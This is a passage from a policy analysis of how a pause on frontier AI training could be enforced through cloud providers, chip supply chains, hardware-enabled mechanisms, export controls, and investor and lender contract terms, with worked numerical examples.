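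Total power use is a weaker sign of training, because climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power for a long time (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Finer measurements work better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the current in a single Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that adjusts the model's parameters.

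The measurements must also have low enough overhead to run on every chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses physical readings that chips always make available, which do not slow the customer's work. By contrast, it describes a method that distinguishes types of inference with 87–93% accuracy but has an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, which no provider could accept across a data centre. However, an operator can fake the chips' own readings, as Gargiulo warns, so an outside measurement of power is more trustworthy.

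Even 97% accuracy would produce many false alarms if prohibited runs were rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are prohibited training runs. If the classifier catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it will flag about 10 prohibited runs and 30 permitted jobs, so about three in four alarms will be false. Repeated measurements would remove random errors, but not those caused by jobs that resemble training.

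*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for identifying AI training from power traces. Each rule classified five non-training loads as training in at least 97% of traces. Two of the rules also missed one form of real training about half the time. A provider that detects training this way therefore has good reason to ask the customer questions, but weak grounds for ending the contract.

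Customers could make prohibited training easier to detect by declaring their work in advance. A provider could then check whether the chips behave as the declared work should, without having to anticipate every form that forbidden training might take. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that was given no examples of training, alongside a classifier that learned from such examples.

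Heim and colleagues say that without access to code and data, a provider cannot verify what data a customer trains on or whether it ran a particular safety test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways for customers to prove such facts while keeping their code and data secret, partly by using special chip features. Demanding direct access instead would meet strong resistance. Egan and Heim expect an industry backlash against any requirement that seriously weakens privacy, and some providers sell services designed to prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data.

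### Customer checks in US law

In 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on an older order from Trump's first term, but the proposal appears never to have taken effect.

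It would have done little to enforce a pause among US developers in any case, because it covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers who use enough compute to train frontier models.

Customer checks have since entered US law through export licences. A rule published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China, including that the recipient screen remote users to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, licence applicants must describe the recipient's screening procedures and list the remote cloud users the recipient intends to serve in countries including Belarus, China and Cuba.

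### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS narrowed that position considerably with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19.

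Under the rule, anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply significant compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS grants or refuses licences case by case. If a data centre begins to serve such companies after it has received the chips, its owner or operator may need the licence instead. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

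"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the chip in the earlier example reaches its speed with 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and 750 such chips reach the limit. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is far below a frontier training cluster. The limit applies to the combined TPP of linked data centres that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator therefore cannot stay under it by spreading one customer's computing over several connected sites.

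Such a limit is easier to apply than a threshold for training compute, because the operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer before any run begins. The rule also shows how quickly a government can give providers new duties. The Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to act without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Foreign governments have a reason to cooperate too, because countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions and new licence rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

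But the rule depends mainly on the customer's identity, and a pause also depends on what the customer does. A provider can comply by keeping a Chinese customer below the limit, without detecting any training runs. The rule does not cover a US developer that rents from a US cloud. During a pause, that developer would still need hundreds of thousands of chips to serve its users, so the provider would have to refuse some of its work and allow the rest.

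The "knowledge" requirement might also lead a provider to prefer not to find out whether a training run is prohibited. US export law deals with this by treating wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. A pause rule would need the same provision, along with a minimum set of checks that every provider must carry out.

### Contract terms for a lawful refusal

A provider that stops supplying a service because the law forbids it has a strong defence against a breach-of-contract claim. Under a voluntary pause, a provider that cuts off a customer for training a powerful but legal model breaches its contract unless the contract allows it to refuse service.

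Standard cloud terms partly solve this. They usually let the provider suspend an account that breaks the law or the provider's acceptable-use policy, and they limit its liability for mistakes. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business suspended Parler, a social network, over violent posts. Parler sued, arguing that it should have had 30 days' notice. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that the contract allowed immediate suspension for a breach and that Parler had not denied breaching it. A frontier developer would deny a breach if the contract prohibited only "unsafe AI development". Large developers also negotiate their own contracts, often worth billions of dollars over several years, and may not accept the standard terms.

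The provider needs the right contract terms in place before a pause begins. The contract should define a breach by reference to the agency's dated notice. It should require the customer to declare large runs and allow the provider to check them using power, network and billing data. It should also set a short deadline for explanations and allow the provider to suspend a customer who misses it, since a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a prohibited run.

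Other contract terms would limit the damage from a suspension. If the provider can suspend just the training run, hospitals and businesses that use the developer's finished models keep their service. If it has to preserve the latest saved copy of the model being trained, the run can resume after a false alarm. The contract should also say who pays for the idle chips. A customer in confirmed breach should keep paying, because a provider that loses the rent every time it enforces the pause will be slow to do so.

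Liability affects whether the provider will act at all. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged run is really prohibited, *F* the penalty for letting a prohibited run continue, and *D* the damages for a wrongful cut-off. Leaving aside lost rent, the provider does better by cutting off the customer if

*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

In the earlier example, one alarm in four was correct, so *q* is 25%. If damages for a mistake are $200 million, the penalty for inaction has to exceed $600 million. If customers' explanations cleared 20 of the 30 innocent jobs, *q* would rise to 50% and a penalty above $200 million would be enough. If the contract also capped damages at $20 million, the penalty would only have to exceed $20 million.

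Keeping suspensions short limits the damages a provider might owe for a mistaken one. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 chips costs $7.2 million a day, so a mistaken two-day suspension would waste about $14 million in rent. The developer might claim far more for falling behind its rivals, though cloud contracts commonly exclude such indirect losses. A law could also protect providers that act in good faith, as US law does for banks that report suspicious transactions. Complete immunity would give providers little reason to be careful, so the law should protect only those that followed the procedure.

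The penalty for inaction must also be credible. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim recount that reports rose sharply after a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

### Split orders, private data centres and foreign clouds

Bank customers responded to the reporting duty by dividing their money into smaller transactions, and Congress eventually made this a crime. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several providers, each of which would see only a modest order. With an alarm at 1.4 million chip-hours and the chip from the earlier example at 40% utilisation, each provider could unknowingly supply about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then need five providers, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need fifty. The parts also have to exchange results over long distances,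 which makes training slower and more expensive. A low compute threshold is therefore easier to evade by splitting than a high one.

Splitting a training run also makes it harder to classify, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Seferis and Fist (2025), cited in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that outsiders can still detect a split run if each provider correctly classifies its own part. Providers could compare their records to put the parts together, but Egan and Heim caution that competition law may restrict this. Alternatively, an agency that received reports from every provider could add up the chip-hours by beneficial owner.

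Heim and colleagues would count a developer that trains in its own data centres as a compute provider, so it could not avoid the rules by calling the work internal. It would keep the same records of chip-hours and power as other providers, but because it would be reporting on itself, those records would be weak evidence without outside inspection.

Developers might also move their work abroad. Heim and colleagues think their scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because training would otherwise shift to places with weaker oversight. The November rule shows that the US can regulate foreign data centres that depend on US chips. The US has much less influence over a Chinese cloud company that uses Chinese chips, so a pause that included China would need the Chinese government to impose similar duties.

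### Providers with a stake in their customers

Like Google, Microsoft and Amazon have close ties to developers they would have to police. Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and Amazon of Anthropic. A provider that owns shares in its customer, as Google does, may lose more on those shares than in rent if it refuses a run. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP brings in about $208 million in rent. If the provider owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and the refusal lowered the developer's value by 1%, the provider would lose another $1 billion on its shares.

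A provider that trains its own models has the opposite temptation, to raise false alarms about competitors. Google competes with Anthropic, so a false alarm that stopped Anthropic's training for a month would help Google's own laboratory. The customer might suspect this motive even if the alarm were honest, and would also have reason to worry about how the provider used the detailed information it collected for the checks.

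Limiting the provider's discretion would reduce both problems. The agency could set the alarm thresholds and require providers to send it every alarm automatically. The provider could suspend a run for a day or two while the agency reviewed the evidence, but only the agency could prolong the suspension or clear the customer. Staff who handle the checks should work separately from those who sell cloud services or train models. The provider's own laboratory should be subject to the same alarms, since otherwise a company like Google could enforce the pause against its rivals while continuing to train its own models.

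## Limiting the supply and use of AI chips

A developer with its own data centres doesn't need a cloud company to train a model, but it does need chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas a chip is a physical object that a supplier can count and withhold. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that draw a lot of power, which makes the run hard to hide.

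### Where the supply chain is narrow

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips by printing circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor.

| Step | Main companies | Share | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI computing power | US |
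| Fabrication | TSMC | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% between them | South Korea, US |

The design figure is an estimate published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, and the fabrication figure is for 2025, from the market analysts TrendForce. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is even higher.

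Refusing to supply AI chipmaking generally affects more companies the earlier it happens in the supply chain, but it also takes longer to work. If Nvidia stopped selling AI chips, Google and Amazon could still use the ones they design themselves. All three companies rely on TSMC to make their chips, so a refusal by TSMC would affect them all. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC uses to print advanced chips, but a refusal to sell more would take years to matter because TSMC could keep using the machines it already has.

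China can partly bypass these companies. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older lithography machines, but in smaller numbers and with lower performance. How long control over the supply chain lasts therefore depends partly on how fast China improves its own supply chain.

### What a supplier can refuse or require

The simplest measure is to refuse to sell the chips. Nvidia has little reason to do this on its own, because a rival such as AMD could take the order. US export law lets officials block sales abroad but not domestic sales, such as one from Nvidia to a developer in California, so stopping those would probably require another legal power.

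A supplier can also attach conditions to a sale. The buyer might agree not to use the chips for a prohibited run, to admit inspectors and to ask for the supplier's consent before reselling. In the US, these promises bind the first buyer but may not bind later ones. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the Supreme Court held that a company cannot use its patents to control a product after selling it. Leasing the chips avoids this problem because the supplier still owns them and can demand them back. Export licences also avoid it because US export rules still apply when a foreign owner resells the chip. Licences can also limit quantities, as under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, which caps exports of a chip at half the volume sold to US customers.

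A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every transfer. Sastry and colleagues include an international register among their proposals. Inspectors could check a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of them were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The register would only cover chips that somebody had entered, so it would have to start with the manufacturers' production records.

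Suppliers also have some control after the sale, because chips need software updates and spare parts. Nvidia already uses software licences to restrict how customers use its products. For example, the licence for its GeForce gaming drivers forbids most use in data centres. But if Nvidia stopped updating a developer's software, the old version would keep working, and a frontier developer has engineers who could maintain it. Withholding security updates could also make the developer's models easier to steal.

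### Chips that are already installed

None of these measures switches off a chip that the developer already has. To see how much this matters, suppose the world's total AI compute grows by a factor *g* each year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the share delivered in the past year is

1 − 1/*g*

Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of today's compute was added in the past year (1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 0.70). If suppliers had stopped selling chips a year ago, the total would be about 30% of the level at which it would stay if they stopped today.

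A developer with 500,000 of the chips used in the earlier examples could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Stopping sales would prevent later growth in compute, but not that run. The table shows total compute under three policies, with today's total set at 100.

| Policy | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on deliveries | 330 | 1,089 |
| Deliveries capped at last year's level | 170 | 239 |
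| No deliveries | 100 | 100 |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes production caps among its mechanisms. Even capping deliveries at last year's level would make the total after two years more than three quarters lower than without a cap. But a cap limits everyone's supply, and frontier developers can outbid universities and hospitals for the remaining chips, so it would need rules on who gets them.

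Better training methods would offset part of the freeze. If they continued to improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of a stock six times as large after a year. Without a freeze, the number of chips would grow too, and the total increase would be about twentyfold (6 × 3.3). The gap between the two cases would probably be wider than these figures suggest, because researchers need compute to find better methods and would have less of it under a freeze.

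Without new supply, the stock of AI chips would shrink slowly. If 10% of chips failed or were retired each year, 59% would still be running after five years. A halt in production would also take time to affect customers, because an advanced chip takes months to make and the supplier could still sell those already in progress.

### Buying chips for a reserve

A government could also buy chips and keep them out of use in a public reserve. It would buy chips when it wanted to slow AI development and release them when it wanted to speed it up, much as some countries do with oil. Sastry and colleagues discuss compute policy as a way to change the overall pace of AI progress, and a reserve is one form this could take.

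Chip makers would have less reason to resist a reserve than a ban, because the government would buy their chips. It could lease some of them to hospitals or safety researchers on strict conditions. But five million chips would cost $200 billion at an assumed price of $40,000 each, and the chips would lose value as newer ones appeared. The extra demand might also encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and the government might be tempted to use its idle chips for a frontier project of its own. Releasing all the chips at the end of the pause would cause the sudden jump in capabilities that the pause was meant to avoid.

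### Controls built into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or server that reports or restricts its use. Unlike a refusal to sell, it can affect chips that a developer already owns.

The simplest kind checks location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

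distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The remaining way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server.

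Location checks of this kind are already in use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. During a pause, the software could reveal that chips had left a registered data centre, but not that a developer was training a forbidden model inside one.

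An expiring licence would do more, since it can stop a chip from working. The chip generates a random number and runs at full speed only after it receives a licence for that number, signed with the licensing authority's secret key. The licence allows a set amount of time or computation, which a counter inside the chip tracks. When that runs out, the chip needs a new licence. The operator can load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip does not have to be online.

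To start a pause, the authority would stop renewing licences. If licences lasted 90 days and expired on evenly spaced dates, half the chips would stop within 45 days and all of them within 90. Shorter licences would make the pause faster, but also increase the damage if the authority's systems failed. A licensed chip would also run whether it was training a model or serving a hospital. If the authority licensed enough chips to keep a developer's products running, the developer could secretly use some for training.

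Limiting the connections between chips could better separate training models from serving them to customers. In one proposal, called a fixed set, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a small, approved group of chips and much more slowly with all others. A set of 256 chips could serve most models but would take about three years to perform a training run of 10^25 FLOP. To finish sooner, a developer would have to connect many sets over the slower links.

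Slow connections would make that difficult. A model with 450 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 900 gigabytes. If data could leave a set at 1 gigabyte per second, sending one full update to another set would take 15 minutes. A training run with 20,000 updates would spend 208 days sending them.

Developers may find ways around such a limit. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips exchange results about 500 times less often than in standard training. In the example, it would cut the 208 days to about 10 hours. The researchers tested it on much smaller models, so it might work less well on frontier models. Even so, a regulator could not assume that a fixed set would remain effective for long. The limit would also do little to restrict AI research agents, which can run on many small groups of chips.

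The three mechanisms are at different stages of development.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What it could do in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips | Find chips that have moved |
| Limit on connections | Chips with slower links sold in China in 2022–23; fixed sets only proposed | Slow down large training runs |
| Expiring licence | Sold as a way to unlock features of Intel server processors; only designs for AI chips | Stop installed chips |

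*Toward a Global Regime* concedes that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require new hardware. They would also take time to spread. If every new chip had a licence mechanism from today and the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, 70% of it would have the mechanism after one year and 91% after two. The share would stop rising if suppliers stopped deliveries, so governments that want to use licences in a pause need to require them well before it begins.

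### Backdoors, stolen keys and misuse

In its 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that building a kill switch into chips would give hackers a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor that let officials read the messages it encrypted. Researchers found flaws that let users tamper with the system. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

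The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, replies that the checks would not create a backdoor, or hidden access to the chip, because the chip's owner would know about the location software and control it. The group says a software update could locate a chip to within about 50 miles without changing the hardware.

Nvidia's objection is weak against location checks, especially now that the company requires them from some of its own customers. It is much stronger against expiring licences, which are a form of kill switch. Someone who stole the authority's key could license forbidden training runs, and an attack on its servers could stop chips around the world. Nvidia also mentions medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but a law could exempt these by covering only chips in large data centres. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale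 computing for similar reasons.

In 2025, James Petrie proposed a design that puts thousands of independent licence checks in each chip, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by disabling just one. A government with its own chip laboratories might still succeed eventually, but a method that takes weeks of laboratory work per chip would be of little use to someone who needs 100,000 of them.

A government could also misuse the power itself, for example by shutting down an ally's data centres during a trade dispute. Sastry and colleagues describe multiparty control, in which several parties must agree before a risky run goes ahead. If a licence needed signatures from four of six governments, no single government could stop the chips or restart them, but any three could stop them by refusing to sign.

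Even this might not reassure foreign buyers. China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that there was one. Suspicion alone prompted that demand, so an openly announced off-switch could push buyers towards Huawei, whose chips the US does not control.

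### What chip export controls have achieved

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives some evidence of how well a government can keep chips from determined buyers. Many chips have got through. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were the chip used in the earlier examples and worked together, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. The smuggled chips went to many different buyers, but a leak that is small by the chip industry's standards can still include enough chips for a frontier training run.

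In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips and pointed out that one Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia built a business that never required it to know where its chips ended up. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he did not believe the company had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

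Recent cases of alleged chip smuggling involve large sums. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia's products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its contracts came to $13.3 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), though that figure is not a measure of how many chips reached China. Wccftech mentions another alleged scheme, in which dummy servers helped hide the smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, that would be about 62,500 chips, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in less than five days.

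Chinese developers have also found legal ways to get compute. Until October 2023, US rules allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links to other chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, adapting its software to the slower links. This suggests that limiting connections between chips may not prevent training, although V3 took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the thresholds under discussion. Other developers rented chips abroad. Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referring to reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November remote-access rule is meant to prevent such use.

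The controls have still made work harder for Chinese laboratories. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A year later, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. These accounts suggest that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, but nobody knows how much faster they would have progressed with unlimited chips.

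US policy has been inconsistent. The government still allows sales of the H200 to China case by case, although the chip is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian companies while the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese ones. Some of the chips in China are therefore there because the US government allowed their sale, not because enforcement failed.

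Export controls offer mixed evidence on whether limiting chips could enforce a pause. They can help the US keep a lead even if many chips get through, because they only have to slow a rival down. A pause has to prevent particular training runs, and one successful smuggler might supply enough chips for such a run. But an American developer would find it harder to hide a missing shipment than a chain of foreign intermediaries would, because it buys openly and its suppliers know it well.

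### The chip bills before Congress

Congress was close to passing tighter export controls in December 2026. The House's final version of the annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The package also targeted chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

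The Chip Security Act matters most for a pause because it would create a system for checking where chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page. The committee's text would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department could choose among options including location signals, company statements and inspections. Companies would have to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm.

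The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not confirm this, but less than three weeks later it required foreign neoclouds to use its own location software.

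In 2025 Foster planned to require that unlicensed chips be unable to start up, but the bill does not go that far. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a provision stating that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might limit how a chip works. This answers Nvidia's main objection, but it also means that the government could locate a chip without being able to disable it.

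*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) identifies weaknesses in the committee's text. The text provides for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first security mechanisms, and the later version allows a year. More advanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes. The Commerce Department would be allowed, but not required, to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help inspectors verify a treaty.

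Even with these changes, the bill would apply only to chips that leave the US. To enforce a pause among American developers, Congress would have to separately require the same register and location checks for chips that stay in the country.

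## Making investment and lending depend on compliance

Frontier developers pay for their chips and cloud services largely with money from investors and lenders. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to list its shares. Funders could withhold money from a developer that breaks a pause, but they cannot switch off a training run. Their influence depends on the terms of their contracts and on how soon the developer needs more money.

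### Private investors

An investor has the most bargaining power before it pays, so it can divide its money into instalments and attach a condition to each. Suppose an investor promises $10 billion in four equal instalments, each payable only after an auditor certifies that the developer has kept to the pause. A developer that breaks the pause after the first instalment loses the remaining $7.5 billion. But another investor may replace that money. If it offers $7.5 billion at a share price 5% lower, the breach costs the developer only about $400 million.

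Investors already use instalments to get changes they want. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI and reserved the right to halve it if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. Amazon paid Anthropic $5 billion up front and made up to $20 billion more conditional on commercial milestones, according to InterCapital. Investors could make instalments depend on compliance with a pause in the same way, provided that the condition is as easy to check as the completion of a restructuring.

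An investor can also ask for a board seat. Its nominee would see the company's plans early, but would have only one vote and would owe loyalty to the company rather than to the investor. A veto is stronger than a board seat. Private investors often have a contractual right to block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company, and they could add the start of a prohibited training run to the list. They could then block a run before it begins, but only if they know about it. Investors also usually lose such vetoes when a company lists its shares. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing its listing in November 2026, so its investors may have one more chance to ask for a veto.

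### Lenders

A lender can put a pause condition in three parts of a loan contract. If the borrower draws the money in stages, the lender can require proof of compliance before each drawdown. It can also add a covenant, a promise that gives the lender defined remedies if the borrower breaks it. Finally, it can list a breach of the pause among the events of default, which allow the lender to stop lending or demand early repayment.

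Developers often leave the borrowing to other companies. In June, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading a $35 billion financing, with Blackstone and several banks, to expand Anthropic's compute. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic (Quartz, 2026). Because Anthropic is not the borrower, a pause covenant would have to appear in the lease as well as the loan. The lease could provide a powerful remedy by letting the company take back its chips if Anthropic broke the covenant.

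Most of the lenders in this deal would have little reason to enforce such a covenant. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for too little, Broadcom, which designed them, has to repay the holders of $30 billion of the debt. Another $4.5 billion has no guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, which is $24 billion. At the higher rate, that part would cost an extra $660 million a year. A covenant that could shut down part of Anthropic's business would add to the risk of non-payment, so lenders without a guarantee would want a higher rate for that too.

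Borrowers also pay for certainty. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, describes the deal as providing "committed, certain capital across a multi-year draw schedule". A lender that made each drawdown conditional on compliance with a pause could lose the business to one that didn't. Lenders could all agree to require the condition, but they might then be sued under competition law, as investors who coordinated their climate policies have been.

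### A sample pause covenant

This covenant assumes that an agency has published a dated notice naming the developer and the prohibited work.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer, or anyone it controls or pays, does AI work that the pause notice prohibits. |
| Proof | An auditor approved by the agency reports every two weeks on how the developer uses its compute. A finding of prohibited work is a breach, and so is a report that arrives more than three days late. |
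| Time to cure | The developer must stop the work within 24 hours of a written warning. Within ten days it must show the auditor that the work has stopped and that nobody can use the resulting model. It can cure only one breach a year. |
| Remedy | The lender stops further payments at once. If the developer does not cure the breach, the interest rate rises by two percentage points, and after 30 days the lender can demand full repayment. The lender needs the agency's consent to waive a breach. |

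The proof may come too late, because a developer could start and finish a training run between two reports. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days. Locking away the model would remove much of the gain, but the staff would keep what they had learned.

The lender may not want to use its strongest remedy, which is to demand immediate repayment. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion and would go bankrupt if it had to repay at once, leaving the lender with $7 billion. Demanding repayment would cost the lender $3 billion, and although the agency can refuse a waiver, it cannot force the lender to make the demand. Many loan contracts also have a cross-default clause, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on the others. The clause increases the penalty, but it can make the lender more reluctant to act because it also makes bankruptcy more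 likely. The automatic remedies are more credible because they cost the lender less.

A loan covenant that added two percentage points of interest to a $10 billion loan would cost the developer $200 million a year, which would not deter a developer that expected to gain $10 billion by breaking the pause. A developer with enough cash could repay the loan, which would end the covenant. It could also dispute the auditor's finding and ask a court to make the lender keep providing money until the case was decided.

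### Shareholders in listed companies

When someone buys shares on a stock exchange, the money goes to the seller, not the company. Holders of public shares therefore have no instalment to withhold and have to rely on voting or threatening to sell.

Shareholder votes have little force when founders control most of them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the founders voted against a pause, it would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Mark Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as do Google's two founders together at its parent, Alphabet. Founders with this much control can also pause over their investors' objections.

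Shareholders can still propose resolutions, although in the US these are usually advisory and the proposer must have held shares for at least a year. In 2024, resolutions asking for reports on the use of AI won about 38% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Neither passed, but that support suggests a request for audited compute figures might do better than a demand for a pause. The figures would also help lenders and officials.

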